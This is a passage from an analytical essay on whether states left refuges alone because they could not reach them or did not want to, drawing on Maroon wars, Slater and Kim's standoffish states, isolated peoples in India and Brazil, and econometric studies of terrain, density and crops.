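Suriname was a Dutch colony of riverside plantations with forest behind them. In 1738 it had about 2,000 white inhabitants, 50,000 enslaved people and an estimated 6,000 Maroons, according to *From Isolation Towards Integration* (de Groot 1977). The largest Maroon peoples were the Saramaka and the Ndyuka (de Groot's "Djuka"). Soldiers began joining the patrols in 1730 and destroyed two well-known villages that year. The authorities burned some of their captives alive as a warning, but people kept escaping.

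In 1749 Governor Mauricius explained why he thought the war was failing. Each expedition cost more than 100,000 guilders and destroyed a few villages and killed or captured a few people, but within a year or two the Maroons had as many villages as before. Enslaved people also learned from the marches which paths led to the Maroons. The Dutch West India Company had bought the whole colony in 1682 for 260,000 guilders, less than the price of three expeditions.

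Mauricius proposed one very large expedition, followed at once by an offer of peace. A force that de Groot puts at 1,000 soldiers destroyed three Saramaka villages and opened talks with Adoe, a chief with about 1,600 people. Adoe accepted peace and waited for the presents that were to confirm it. The colony's councillors objected to the cost of sending thirty soldiers with the presents, and sent a few white men and twenty carriers instead. A rival chief killed them all. When Adoe received nothing, he concluded that the peace was a trick and went back to war.

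The lasting treaties came a decade later. The Ndyuka, who then numbered about 600, had been leaving letters offering peace at the plantations they raided. The colony signed with them in October 1760 and with the Saramaka in September 1762, using the Jamaican treaty as its model. The Ndyuka kept their freedom and their land, provided they stayed at least two days' journey from any plantation. They had to hand over new runaways, for whom the colony paid between 10 and 50 guilders each. One expedition cost as much as 2,000 rewards at the highest rate. The colony also sent the Ndyuka regular gifts and posted a soldier among them to report on whether they kept the terms.

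Peace with these groups did not end the colony's wars. From 1769 it fought the Boni, a newer group of a few hundred Maroons who had settled closer to the plantations. A patrol found their fortified village, Boekoe, in September 1771, and the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Map of the attack on the village of Buku* records that the army took a year to capture it. The governor built a line of military posts around the plantations and bought enslaved men from their owners to serve as soldiers. He also asked the Netherlands for 1,200 troops, and 800 arrived in 1773. The troops eventually pushed the Boni far into the interior. The fighting ended in 1793, after the Ndyuka, former opponents whom the colony had encouraged to turn on the Boni, killed the Boni chief. The colony had called expeditions unaffordable in 1749, yet it paid for more than twenty years of war against this smaller enemy.

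### Palmares, which fell in 1694

Palmares was a group of Maroon settlements in the hills of Pernambuco, in north-eastern Brazil. Cultural Survival reports that contemporary estimates of its population ranged from 11,000 to 30,000. Even the lowest would make it far larger than any Maroon community in Jamaica. The Dutch, who held Pernambuco for a time, sent an expedition in 1645 that reached one of the main towns and found it empty.

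After Portugal recovered the region, the attacks became more frequent. History Today's *Zambi of Palmares is Beheaded* counts 14 expeditions between 1672 and 1686 and calls them all unsuccessful, which is true only in the sense that none of them ended Palmares. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Original documents reveal new aspects of the history of Palmares*, an article on the historian Silvia Lara's work, describes how colonial troops destroyed the main settlements and brought the leader, Gana Zumba, to make peace in 1678. He agreed to obey the colonial government and hand over everyone who had not been born in Palmares. The others would be free and have land at Cucaú. Within two years, an assassin had killed Gana Zumba, and colonial troops had destroyed Cucaú and re-enslaved its people. Those who had rejected the agreement held out on a fortified mountain under another leader, Zumbi.

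The colony then changed its methods. In 1687 the governor signed a contract with Domingos Jorge Velho, who led a band of frontier fighters of Portuguese and Amerindian descent from São Paulo. The contract promised them captives and land, so the conquest would partly pay for itself. Velho's men were used to the forest, but he still described the approach to Palmares as the "most inhospitable and hunger-ridden wilderness in the world" (quoted in Lyons 2024, *Palmares*). The colony also had bases closer to the fighting. Silva shows in *Muralhas do Sertão* that it settled Indigenous people in villages where the Palmares raids were most frequent, and that these villages lodged soldiers on their way to the war, serving the same purpose as the depots in the porter example.

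After two years of fighting, the defenders had only one stronghold left, Macaco, which stood by a precipice behind walls and spiked pits. It held out for 42 days. On the night of 5 February 1694, the people inside tried to break through the Portuguese lines, and Lyons says about 200 fell in the dark. Colonial troops killed Zumbi the following year, though the last settlement survived until 1714.

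Palmares is the hardest of the three cases to reconcile with the view that terrain alone kept states out. The mountain was as steep in 1694 as in 1672, and the government took it by persisting, hiring men who were better at this kind of war and basing them nearer. The size of Palmares probably worked against it too, because thousands of people in walled towns are easier to find and besiege than a few dozen in huts. De Groot and colleagues describe Maroon camps in Cuba that rarely held more than 50 people, where attackers seldom caught more than three at a time. Many of those camps outlasted decades of costly pursuit.

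### How far "could not" means "not at that price"

Soldiers reached the refuges in all three wars. They burned Nanny Town and the Saramaka villages, and walked through an empty town at Palmares in 1645. But they failed to catch the inhabitants or to stay long enough to stop them rebuilding, as the Spaniards had failed after burning Tonglo in the Cordillera. An army could not remain in the forest for months on end at a cost the colony would bear.

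Governments in Jamaica, Suriname and Brazil later spent more on fighting Maroons, or spent their money better, and won or came close to winning. Tropical fever or a route without water could stop an army however much a government spent, but distance and rough ground mostly protected refuges by making campaigns more expensive.

The treaties are weaker evidence of inability than they seem, because a treaty gives a government an alternative to conquest or continued raids. Suppose raids and escapes cost a colony 100 a year, and a treaty that costs 10 a year prevents 80 of the damage. The colony still loses 30 a year under the treaty, so conquest would save it at most 30, compared with 100 if there were no treaty. If conquest costs 60 a year, the colony should fight when it cannot get a treaty and sign one when it can. Signing therefore shows that the colony preferred peace to the cost of further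 war, but it may still have been able to afford conquest.

Even so, the Maroon wars are strong evidence against the idea that remote peoples survived only because nobody wanted what they had. Colonies tried for decades to get rid of these communities and mostly had to accept less. As with Spain in the Cordillera, the colony lacked the means more than the home government did. Suriname's councillors would not pay for thirty soldiers to escort a peace offering, and they could hardly have financed a long war in the forest. The Dutch Republic could, and it sent 800 men after the colony's own efforts had failed.

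## The view that rulers preferred to keep their distance

The planters of Jamaica and Suriname did not much want to govern the Maroons. They wanted the raids and escapes to stop, and once they had treaties that promised this, they let the Maroons run their own villages. Slater and Kim, who are political scientists, think governments reason this way far more often than scholars assume. Their *Standoffish States* is a reply to James Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), which argues that practically every state wants to count, tax and standardise the people inside its borders. (James Scott is not the William Henry Scott who wrote about the Igorots.)

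Slater and Kim answer that rulers aim first to prevent challenges to their power and care less about revenue. The absence of officials from a district can therefore be a success, if staying away avoids provoking the people there and no revolt follows. They call a state standoffish if it deliberately avoids detailed knowledge, routine administration and cultural assimilation of a large part of its population. The people it avoids need not live far away. Slater and Kim point to poor neighbourhoods in Jakarta, Cairo and Washington where the police arrive late and leave quickly, even though government offices are within walking distance.

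### How fear of revolt changes the calculation

This argument adds the risk of revolt to the comparison of yield and cost. As before, v is the yearly yield of a district and h the yearly cost of holding it. Write p for the yearly chance of a revolt if the state stays out, q for the chance if it governs, and L for what a revolt would cost. Leaving aside the cost of conquest, governing is worthwhile if

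(v − h) + (p − q) × L > 0.

Suppose a district yields 100 a year in taxes, costs 60 to hold, and could produce a revolt costing 1,000. If the district is quiet, the arrival of tax collectors might raise the risk of revolt from 2 to 10 percent. The ruler would gain 40 a year but lose an expected 80, so he should stay out. If rebels are already organising there, the risk might be 20 percent without officials and 10 percent with them. Governing would then leave him 140 better off, with 40 from net revenue and 100 from the lower risk of revolt. A ruler who looked only at revenue would govern the district in both cases.

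### Four ways to avoid governing

Slater and Kim describe four practices that spare a government the work of administration:

- Indirect rule leaves a group to local strongmen, who are expected to keep it quiet.
- Divide and conquer sets groups against one another instead of assimilating them.
- Militarised pacification terrorises and destroys the strongest opponents without bringing the remaining population under regular administration.
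- Forcible expulsion drives an unwelcome group out of the territory.

Two of the four are extremely violent, and Slater and Kim warn readers not to confuse standoffish rule with sympathetic rule.

### Why Slater and Kim chose insurgencies

If governments care most about challenges to their power, an armed revolt should give them the strongest reason to find out who lives in a district and govern it closely. Slater and Kim reason that if governments hold back even then, they must hold back very often where nobody is rebelling.

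Slater and Kim expect that a government is most likely to extend its administration when a left-wing revolt reaches the cities and comes from an ethnic minority, because it then frightens many elites at once. Landlords can often control peasant rebels from the majority population without help from the capital. Slater and Kim expect governments to respond to separatists mostly by killing and expelling them.

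In Malaya, communists rose against British rule in 1948 with support from ethnic Chinese squatters who lived along the edge of the jungle. Officials had let the squatter settlements grow since the war because they saw no urgency. The British relied on force alone until 1950, when they began moving squatters into "New Villages" that were in effect prison camps. The government had reported in 1949 that defeating the revolt would require police stations, schools and clinics, but the New Villages had little administration before 1952. The British greatly expanded administration there only after the assassination of Sir Henry Gurney, their highest official in Malaya.

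Malaya supports the argument best of the three cases, because within a few years the colonial government did what it had not bothered to do before. That suggests it had been more unwilling than unable. But the Korean War had meanwhile raised the prices of Malayan rubber and tin, so the government had more money as well as more to fear.

In the Philippines, landowning families dominated the provinces and national politics. They faced the Huks, a peasant army that grew out of the resistance to Japan. In January 1946 the interior secretary gave 5,000 machine guns to local police in central Luzon, and landlords' private guards also fought the peasants. By 1950 some Huk leaders thought they could take power within two years. Ramon Magsaysay, who became defence minister that September, merged the national constabulary with the army and disbanded the private guards. After the army contained the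 revolt, the central government withdrew from the countryside again.

It is hard to say what "the state" preferred here, because the landowners who ran it had their own reasons not to want a strong central administration. The government also had limited means. Magsaysay's officers typically had to buy weapons from the private forces because they could not confiscate them.

Burma's army has fought Karen and other minority rebels since shortly after independence in 1948. The army purged its Karen units that year, and many of the soldiers joined the revolt. From the 1960s its "Four Cuts" campaign tried to deprive rebels of food, funds, intelligence and recruits, largely by emptying the districts where they lived. Slater and Kim cite a conservative estimate that four decades of such campaigns killed 500,000 people in the frontier regions. James Scott sees these campaigns as an attempt to standardise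 the minorities. Slater and Kim reply that the army wanted to be rid of the minorities, unlike the precolonial Burmese kings in Scott's account, who wanted more manpower.

They are right that the army was not trying to register or tax these people, but it doesn't follow that the government could have done so. By their own account, the civil administration declined while the army grew, and Burma could not collect revenue effectively. The government may have relied on expulsion partly because it had few employees other than soldiers.

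### Telling unwillingness from incapacity

People in a village that no official has ever visited cannot tell whether the government is unwilling or unable to govern them. Slater and Kim therefore look at places where staying away was dangerous for the government. If the government still did not try to administer such a place until force had repeatedly failed, they infer that it had been unwilling. They also cite Alisha Holland's research on Chile and Colombia, where politicians choose not to enforce some laws against the urban poor even though the state is able to.

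The answer works where there is separate evidence that the state could act, as there is for Chile and, to a lesser extent, Malaya, but it doesn't work for Burma. A government in danger may have less money and fewer loyal officials than in peacetime, so danger alone doesn't show that it could act.

The theory could also fit any outcome, since a state's absence can be counted as success and its presence as a response to fear. Slater and Kim reduce this risk by suggesting that a state has failed when it cannot tame or appease its challengers, however it deals with them. By that standard, British policy in Malaya was failing until 1952, and Burma's has failed for most of the country's independent history.

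A state's willingness to govern an area can also change because what governing involves has changed. Hutchcroft (2015), in *Governing Southeast Asia*, summarises Andrew Walker's argument that James Scott was right about Asian states in the past but no longer is. These states once taxed farmers, who tried to escape notice, but now they subsidise them, and farmers try to qualify for the help. If so, a modern government that starts administering a poor district may have to pay for schools and subsidies, which gives it an economic reason to stay away.

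### India's exclusion zone around North Sentinel

Inability to reach a refuge is a much less plausible explanation for its survival when the government patrols the area by boat and forbids people to enter. India's rules for North Sentinel are based on The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette's *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* (1956). The regulation's stated purpose was to protect the interests of "socially and economically backward" tribes. It allowed the islands' chief commissioner to reserve land for them and bar outsiders without a pass. Offenders faced up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. An April 1957 notice reserved all of North Sentinel, and the exclusion zone now extends five kilometres out to sea.

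The law restricted outsiders long before the official landings ended in 2004. According to the environmental group WRM, the government gave up trying to make contact after a campaign by local organisations and Survival International, which defends the rights of Indigenous peoples. The state's restraint is therefore partly a result of campaigning.

The main public-health reason for leaving the Sentinelese alone is that they have no immunity to many common diseases. Survival International says that the neighbouring Great Andamanese peoples lost as much as 99 percent of their population after outsiders arrived. Newsweek Pakistan's *American missionary’s death sparks interest about isolated community that avoids outside contact* quotes an interview with the anthropologist T. N. Pandit, who had visited North Sentinel about half a century earlier. He said that the Sentinelese "would disappear in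 an epidemic" and that the Andaman tribes in closest contact with outsiders had suffered most.

The moral reason for staying away is that the Sentinelese have made clear they want no visitors. In 2018 they shot dead John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had slipped past the patrols. The authorities left his body on the island and arrested none of the islanders. This was an unusually large concession, because most governments would feel obliged to investigate a killing on their territory on the spot.

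The patrols do not keep everyone out. Police arrested two fishermen near the island in February 2026, and the Andaman police chief told Arab News that poachers had come within the five-kilometre limit. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), the researcher Manish Chandi describes trawlers and poachers taking the sharks, lobsters and turtles that island communities eat. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in the official visits, now argues for tightly regulated meetings so that someone can warn the Sentinelese about intruders.

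The Indian government still wants to know how many people live on the island, which gives some support to James Scott. Down To Earth's *The Sentinelese and other tribes of the Andamans are minuscule in number* reports that the 2011 census listed 15 Sentinelese, whom officials had counted from a distance. The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025) reports that the tribal affairs ministry has considered a "non-invasive thermal census" for the 2027 count, which would presumably detect body heat without anyone landing.

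In the same census, India has no such scruple about Bastar, a forested region in central India. A Maoist insurgency kept census takers out of some villages there in 2011, and Hindustan Times' *Through forests and across streams* (2026) describes teams now trekking through the forest to record the residents. India went into Bastar once it could count people there safely, but it is looking for a way to avoid landing on North Sentinel, which it can already reach.

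### Brazil's policy of no contact

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian governments sent expeditions to contact isolated peoples, often ahead of roads and settlers. Epidemics then killed a large share of many groups. In 1987 the Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, reversed the policy at the urging of field agents who had led such expeditions, including Sydney Possuelo. Its agents would now seek contact only if a group's survival was in danger. The 1988 constitution added a legal reason by recognising Indigenous peoples' rights to the lands they traditionally occupy.

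FUNAI enforces the policy by marking out territories and posting protection units to watch them. Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026) describes this work in the land of the Kawahiva, an isolated people in Mato Grosso. In June and July 2026, agents spent 60 days cutting a path around its 411,000 hectares and putting up about 140 signs. Agents can enter the land, since federal agents photographed a Kawahiva person in 2013.

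Brazil is better evidence of moral restraint than North Sentinel, because loggers and farmers want the Kawahiva's land and the government gives something up by protecting it. But FUNAI confirmed in 1999 that the Kawahiva were there and began demarcating the territory in 2001. The government took 25 years to mark the boundary, so protecting the Kawahiva was not a high priority.

On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a village of the Guajajara, another Indigenous people, in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, according to Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Troubling' Sign as Isolated Awá Seek Yams in Rare Contact* (2026) says they approached a government post. They asked for yams and soon went back into the forest. Guajajara leaders thought some of the children and older people looked very thin.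 FUNAI activated a contingency plan for the group's health and safety, and told Mongabay it would keep respecting their right to self-determination. Nobody outside the group knows why they came. If they were starving, FUNAI's policy of respecting their isolation would conflict with its duty to keep them alive.

### Economic, political and moral reasons

Herbst, Slater and Kim, and the officials who defend the no-contact policies would all say that a state chose not to govern. But they give different reasons, and each reason would stop applying under different conditions.

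| Reason for staying away | What should end the restraint | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Economic: governing the place would cost more than it yields | Cheaper access or a valuable discovery | A change in public opinion |
| Political: governing would provoke trouble, or is not needed to prevent it | Inhabitants who threaten the government or shelter its enemies | A modest rise in revenue |
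| Moral: the people have a right to be left alone, or contact would kill them | A change of law or government, or a gain large enough to outweigh the scruple | Cheaper access |

The consequences for the inhabitants would also depend on why the ruler came. A ruler who comes because a district has become profitable will want taxpayers and workers, so he has some reason to keep the inhabitants alive, while one who feels threatened may send only soldiers, as Burma did. Moral restraint can also end in part. Better vaccines, for example, would weaken the argument for staying away to prevent disease, but not the argument that the Sentinelese do not want visitors.

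Governments act for several reasons at once, and Great Nicobar, a second Indian island, shows how much that matters. It is home to the Shompen, some of whom live in voluntary isolation, and the 1957 notice that reserved North Sentinel reserved it too. India is now spending $9 billion on a port, an airport and a city there, according to *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers* (Khandekar and Nair, 2026). Chandi told Mongabay that the project overlaps the Shompen's dwellings and foraging grounds and that they have not consented to it.

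The 1956 regulation always allowed this, because it let the chief commissioner redraw reserves and allot land to outsiders "in the public interest". The two islands are not perfectly comparable, since Great Nicobar already has a few thousand settlers. Still, the same government is protecting one isolated people while building a city on another's land, and the most obvious difference is that it has a use for Great Nicobar.

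## What statistical studies show about density, terrain and crops

Great Nicobar and North Sentinel differ in size, settlers and value as a port, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered most. Economists have tried to address this problem by comparing many societies or countries to see which features of a place best predict whether it had a state.

Several of these studies score a people by the number of levels of authority it had above the village. This score is only a rough guide to refuges, because it does not distinguish a people that had fled from a king from one that no king had heard of.

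### Population density

If sparse land was not worth ruling, as Herbst argues, densely settled places should have had stronger states. The economist James Robinson (2002), in a review essay on Herbst's *States and Power in Africa*, objected that the reverse is often true among Europe's former colonies. Many of those with the strongest states today, such as the United States and Australia, were among the most sparsely populated in 1500, while Mexico, Peru and India were densely populated. Robinson conceded that Africa might be different.

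His objection counts against density as a general law of state-building, but it is less relevant to refuges. Settlers in the United States and Australia displaced most of the earlier inhabitants and built governments for themselves, so their success doesn't show that taxing the people who lived there in 1500 would have been profitable.

Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson (2013) later tested the argument on societies as they were before colonial rule, in *Political Centralization in Pre-Colonial Africa*. They used data on 186 societies worldwide, 40 of them in sub-Saharan Africa, that anthropologists had scored on many traits. The centralisation score runs from 1, for no authority above the local community, to 5, for a large state with four levels of such authority. Population density has seven steps, from less than one person per five square miles to more than 500 per square mile.

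Outside Africa, each extra step of density goes with 0.386 more levels of authority. In Africa the figure is 0.069, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. A society three steps denser than another would therefore have, on average, 1.2 more levels outside Africa and 0.2 more within it. The published test result implies a range of roughly −0.14 to 0.28 for Africa, so density may have had a modest effect there, though probably smaller than elsewhere.

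The results for war are similar. Societies that were attacked more often were somewhat more centralised outside Africa, but not within it. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson count this against Herbst, who applies a European theory of the state to Africa. But Herbst thinks African rulers seldom fought over territory, so he would expect war to have had little or no effect there. The result for density is harder for him to explain.

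The correlation outside Africa does not prove that density produces states, because a state can also make its territory more populous. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson give the example of the Kuba kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which a king named Shyaam probably founded in the 1620s. Under the kings, men married younger and started farm work earlier, farmers harvested maize two or three times a year, and output per head doubled. The Lele, a closely related people across the Kasai River, had no state and harvested once a year.

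Because a king could affect density but not slope, soil or climate, Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson used only the part of density that those three factors could predict. The estimated worldwide effect rose to 0.590 levels per step, and they again found no effect in Africa. But the three factors predict density so weakly in their African sample that the second African result adds little to the first.

The sample's main weakness is that it covers only forty societies, whereas Henn and Robinson start from a list of 487 ethnic groups to estimate how many separate polities Africa had in 1880. Still, some of the forty are hard to reconcile with any simple theory of density. The Igbo and Tiv of Nigeria and the Kikuyu of Kenya lived on fertile, crowded land without states, while the Tswana had states on dry land with few people.

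Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson suspect that the reason lies in how people organised themselves. In many stateless societies, especially in East Africa, men initiated at the same time formed an age set, a group with lifelong ties across families. These ties may have made it hard for one family to dominate the others. If so, the inhabitants of a crowded district could make it hard to rule even without mountains or swamps to protect them. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson had not yet tested this idea.

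### Land abundance and trade

The economist James Fenske gives Herbst more support, though his study concerns land rights and slavery and so tests Herbst's premises but not his conclusion about states. In the first version of *Does land abundance explain African institutions?* (2012), Fenske argued that plentiful land and scarce labour had shaped African institutions before colonial rule. People had rights over land where it was good and densely settled, and they kept slaves where density was intermediate. This fits Herbst's claim that rulers with open land around them wanted captives more than territory.

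Fenske was more cautious in a revised version from July 2012, which covers 1,205 societies matched to maps of soil, climate and terrain. Societies with land quality one standard deviation higher were 5 percentage points more likely to have land rights. The difference disappeared when he compared societies only with others in the same part of the world. Land abundance might therefore help explain why Africa differed from Asia, but it does little to explain the differences between African districts, which are what matter for a refuge.

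His data also suggest that Herbst exaggerates how freely available land was in Africa. Among the African societies with information on the subject, 93 percent had some form of land rights, compared with 83 percent in the region that covers India and East Asia. The measure is crude, since it counts a village's loose claim to its fields the same as a title deed.

In a separate paper, *Ecology, trade and states in pre-colonial Africa* (2012), Fenske found that African societies in ecologically varied places had more centralised states, which he attributes to trade between zones that produced different goods. Herbst had treated such variety as a burden on governments. Fenske's result suggests that rulers often gained more from the trade than they lost from the variety. If so, a thinly settled district could be valuable to a ruler because merchants crossed it, and figures for average density would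 not show this.

### Rugged terrain and the slave trades

The best statistical evidence for the access explanation comes from slave raiding. Between 1400 and 1900, slave traders took more than 18 million people out of Africa across the Atlantic, the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Raiders from other African groups captured most of them. *Ruggedness* (Nunn and Puga 2012) examines whether rough country protected people from the raids. It describes the Dogon of Mali, who hid in rugged terrain that raiders could not storm, and the Bassari of Senegal, who fortified a cave against Fulani raiders.

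Nunn and Puga measured ruggedness from a grid of elevations about a kilometre apart. For each point they took the difference in height from each of its eight neighbours, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. They then averaged the results over each country. Mauritania, which is almost flat, scores 0.115, Zimbabwe 1.19, Djibouti 2.43 and Lesotho 6.20.

By this measure, African countries are less rugged on average than other countries, scoring 1.11 against 1.42 in Nunn and Puga's *Additional tables for Ruggedness* (2010). The daunting geography Herbst describes must therefore consist mostly of distance, disease, and rivers and coasts that ships could not use.

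Across 49 African countries, ruggedness alone accounts for 29 percent of the variation in how many people slavers took per unit of land. That could be because fewer people lived in the hills, so Nunn and Puga controlled for population density in 1400, along with soil, climate and distance to the slave markets. The effect shrank by about a quarter but remained clear. With these controls, a country as rugged as Djibouti would have lost about 70 percent fewer people per unit of land than an otherwise similar country as rugged as Zimbabwe.

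This is strong evidence that access mattered, because buyers on the coast had no reason to pay less for captives from rugged terrain. Raiders wanted these people, so if they took fewer of them, it was probably because capturing them was harder or more dangerous. The value explanation easily accounts for why nobody taxed a poor mountain village, but it has trouble accounting for this result.

Fenske found that, within sub-Saharan Africa, a society whose land was one standard deviation more rugged had nearly twice the population density, with elevation, soil and climate held equal. Rulers who went where the taxpayers were would have entered rugged land rather than avoided it. Fenske doesn't show why so many people lived there, but flight from raiders is a plausible reason.

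The main weakness of Nunn and Puga's study is that each country has a single score, so it can't show whether the people taken from Cameroon, for example, came from its plains or its mountains. The African countries in the data also include the Seychelles, very rugged islands that had no permanent inhabitants until the eighteenth century. Controlling for density should remove much of that problem, but population figures for 1400 are mostly guesses.

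Raiding is easier than governing, so terrain that kept out raiders would probably have hindered a small garrison even more. A government with a large army might have overcome such terrain, as the Portuguese eventually did at Palmares.

### Crops that a ruler can take

A district may produce plenty of food and still be worth little to a ruler who can't carry any of it away. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that states arose where people depended on grain, because grain is easy to seize. It ripens at a known time, and farmers have to store it to eat for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to look for. Mayshar and colleagues quote James Scott's remark that "History records no cassava states". Cassava is harder to seize because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest.

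Roots and tubers are also heavy, since about 70 percent of their weight is water. The porter in the earlier supply example had nothing left to deliver after twelve and a half days' walk. If he carried and ate roots instead of grain, he would need about three kilograms a day and would reach that limit in about four days. Anyone hauling taxes paid in cassava would face the same problem, even if the roots did not spoil.

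Mayshar and colleagues first tested the argument on more than 1,200 societies. Rulers may order people to grow grain, so a simple correlation between grain and hierarchy would not show that grain led to hierarchy. They therefore used soil and climate to estimate how much more food grain could yield than roots and tubers in each place, and predicted from this which societies grew grain. Growing grain was associated with considerably more levels of authority. Peoples who lived on roots had about as few levels as peoples who did not farm at all, and more productive land had no positive effect of its own.

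That sample overrepresents isolated peoples, mostly as they were in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and an unmeasured feature of the land could still explain the result. In a second test, Mayshar and colleagues largely avoided this problem by following the territories of 159 present-day countries through time, at fifty-year intervals. After 1492, ships carried maize and potatoes out of the Americas and wheat and rice into them, which changed what farmers could grow on land that was otherwise the same. Political hierarchy grew where the new crops increased the advantage of grain over roots, but not where they only made the land more productive.

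The second test isn't perfect either, because European conquest spread over much of the world in the same centuries as the crops. It also relies on modern borders, which don't match those of most early states. But the two tests have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion, which makes the argument more convincing than either test would alone.

The findings also raise a doubt about Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson's attempt to isolate the effect of density. They assumed that good farmland affects government only by supporting more people. But if some of that land is good for grain in particular, it may attract tax collectors regardless of how many people live on it.

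This seems to support the value explanation, because rulers ignored food they could not use, but crops also affect how hard a place is to control. *Crop cycles and hierarchy*, a 2022 paper by a doctoral student at Aix-Marseille University, concerns places where neighbouring fields ripened at different times. Tax collectors there had to stay much longer, often longer than an early state could manage, so a ruler might have wanted the harvest but been unable to collect it.

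The inhabitants' choice of crops also partly determines what their land is worth to others. In Mayshar and colleagues' mathematical model, farmers plant grain instead of roots only where grain's higher yield makes up for what tax collectors or bandits will take. Hill people could therefore eat well by growing roots, which would make them unattractive to a king.

### Distance from the capital in modern Africa

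In *National Institutions and Subnational Development in Africa* (2014), Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou used modern data to examine whether government weakens with distance from the capital. Colonial borders had split more than 200 ethnic groups between neighbouring countries, so they compared parts of the same group's homeland on either side of a border, using the light visible from satellites at night as a measure of economic activity. On average, the side with the better-run government was no brighter, but national institutions made more difference near the capital than further away.

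This fits Herbst's picture of governments that rule a core and little else. But one would expect weak government far from the capital whether the state can't get there or doesn't care to. Night light is also a rough measure in remote country, much of which is completely dark.

Müller-Crepon (2021), in *State Reach and Development in Africa since the 1960s*, followed the same places over time. He used software to extract roads from scanned Michelin maps from 23 years. He then calculated the driving time to the national and regional capitals from every part of the continent. The average person was 11.7 hours from the national capital in 1966 and 9.3 hours in 2016. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo the median was still 34.3 hours. Places closer to a capital had more police, schools and clinics, so travel time seems a fair measure of the state's presence.

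He then used records of 2.1 million people's schooling and 2.9 million births to measure what happened when a place's travel time to the national capital changed. Comparing each place with itself removes the influence of mountains and soil, which stay the same. When the journey fell from two hours to one, the share of people who had attended primary school rose by 1.1 percentage points, and infant mortality fell by 0.38 percentage points. By the same estimate, halving a 34-hour journey would raise school attendance by about 1.8 points, from an average of 70 percent. Gains of this size would help remote districts but still leave them far behind.

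Better access seems to have mattered, but most of the effect on schooling and infant deaths came from governments moving their capitals or from new countries acquiring their own. New roads had a smaller effect on schooling, and Müller-Crepon detected none on infant deaths. A new capital shortens the journey, but it can also change whose welfare the government cares about. South Sudan's government in Juba had reasons to serve the south that the government in Khartoum had lacked. The stronger effect of new capitals may therefore reflect governments' willingness to provide services as much as their ability to reach people. People also want schools and clinics, so the spread of these services doesn't show how easily a government could tax or conscript people who resisted.

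### Why correlations can't separate high cost from low value

Steep land usually yields less and costs more to control. In terms of value and cost, V might fall by *b* for each unit of steepness, *s*, while C rises by *d*:

V = 100 − *bs* and C = 20 + *ds*, so V − C = 80 − (*b* + *d*)*s*.

A ruler who has the means to take a place does so if V − C is above zero. A researcher who compares many places at a single point in time can see how quickly rule disappears as the land gets steeper, but that rate depends only on the sum of *b* and *d*. The sum is 10 in both of the invented countries below, although *b* is 8 and *d* is 2 in the one with poor hills, while *b* is 2 and *d* is 8 in the one with inaccessible hills.

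| Steepness | V and C where the hills are poor | V and C where the hills are inaccessible | Does the state rule there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 and 24 | 96 and 36 | Yes, in both countries |
| 6 | 52 and 32 | 88 and 68 | Yes, in both countries |
| 10 | 20 and 40 | 80 and 100 | No, in either country |

The map of state rule would look the same whether states could not reach an area or chose not to rule it, so a larger sample would not help separate the two explanations. Population density can't separate them either, because it affects both how much a state gains from ruling an area and how hard the area is to rule. The correlation between density and states outside Africa therefore supports Herbst's account, which includes both reasons, but it can't show which reason kept states out.

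Nunn and Puga's study largely avoids the problem because raiders could sell a captive from the hills for as much as one from the plains. This means *b* is close to zero and the effect of ruggedness is nearly all *d*, so the result favours access. Mayshar and colleagues provide the best evidence for value, because they found that more food did not bring more government unless a ruler could take it. However, part of the effect they found may come from the cost of collection. Müller-Crepon's result favours access where roads changed but does not settle the question where capitals moved. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou's result fits either explanation.

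We can tell the two invented countries apart by changing only the cost of control. Suppose engineers build roads that halve *d*. At steepness 10, control of the poor hills now costs 30 and is still worth only 20, so the state stays out. Control of the inaccessible hills now costs 60 and is worth 80, so the state moves in.

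## What happened when medicine, steamboats and railways made access cheaper

Tropical Africa became much easier to enter in the nineteenth century, which comes close to an experiment on whether states had stayed out because they could not reach it or because they chose to. The change mattered mainly to Europeans, because disease had been their greatest obstacle.

### Disease on the West African coast

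Curtin (1961), in *The White Man's Grave*, estimates that 300 to 700 of every thousand Europeans who arrived on the West African coast in the late eighteenth century died within a year. Among those who survived the first year, perhaps 80 to 120 per thousand died each year after that. The main killers were malaria and yellow fever. People born on the coast caught malaria as infants, and many died of it. The survivors kept a strong resistance as long as mosquitoes kept reinfecting them.

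Britain tried several times to settle or garrison the coast. In April 1792 a party of 269 left England for the island of Bulama, and by November 1793 all but nine had died or deserted. Three governors of Sierra Leone died in successive years from 1826 to 1828. In 1830 the government decided to withdraw as many Europeans as it could from the colony and eventually to fill all its posts with people of African descent.

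A few European merchants and officials had nevertheless lived on the coast for centuries, so disease made a European presence very dangerous but not impossible. Between 1819 and 1836, British enlisted men there died at an average rate of 483 per thousand a year. To keep 100 soldiers at their posts, the army had to send about 48 replacements every year, not counting replacements for men who went home sick. African kings did not lose soldiers at this rate, because their men had grown up with the same diseases. Malaria therefore can't explain why a neighbouring African kingdom left a refuge alone, though it may have kept Europeans out of the interior.

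### The Niger expeditions of 1841 and 1854

Steamboats reached the Niger before doctors knew how to keep their crews alive. In 1832 the shipbuilder Macgregor Laird sent two steamers up the river to trade, and 39 of the 47 Europeans on the expedition died (Mitcham 2010, *Patrolling the White Man's Grave*).

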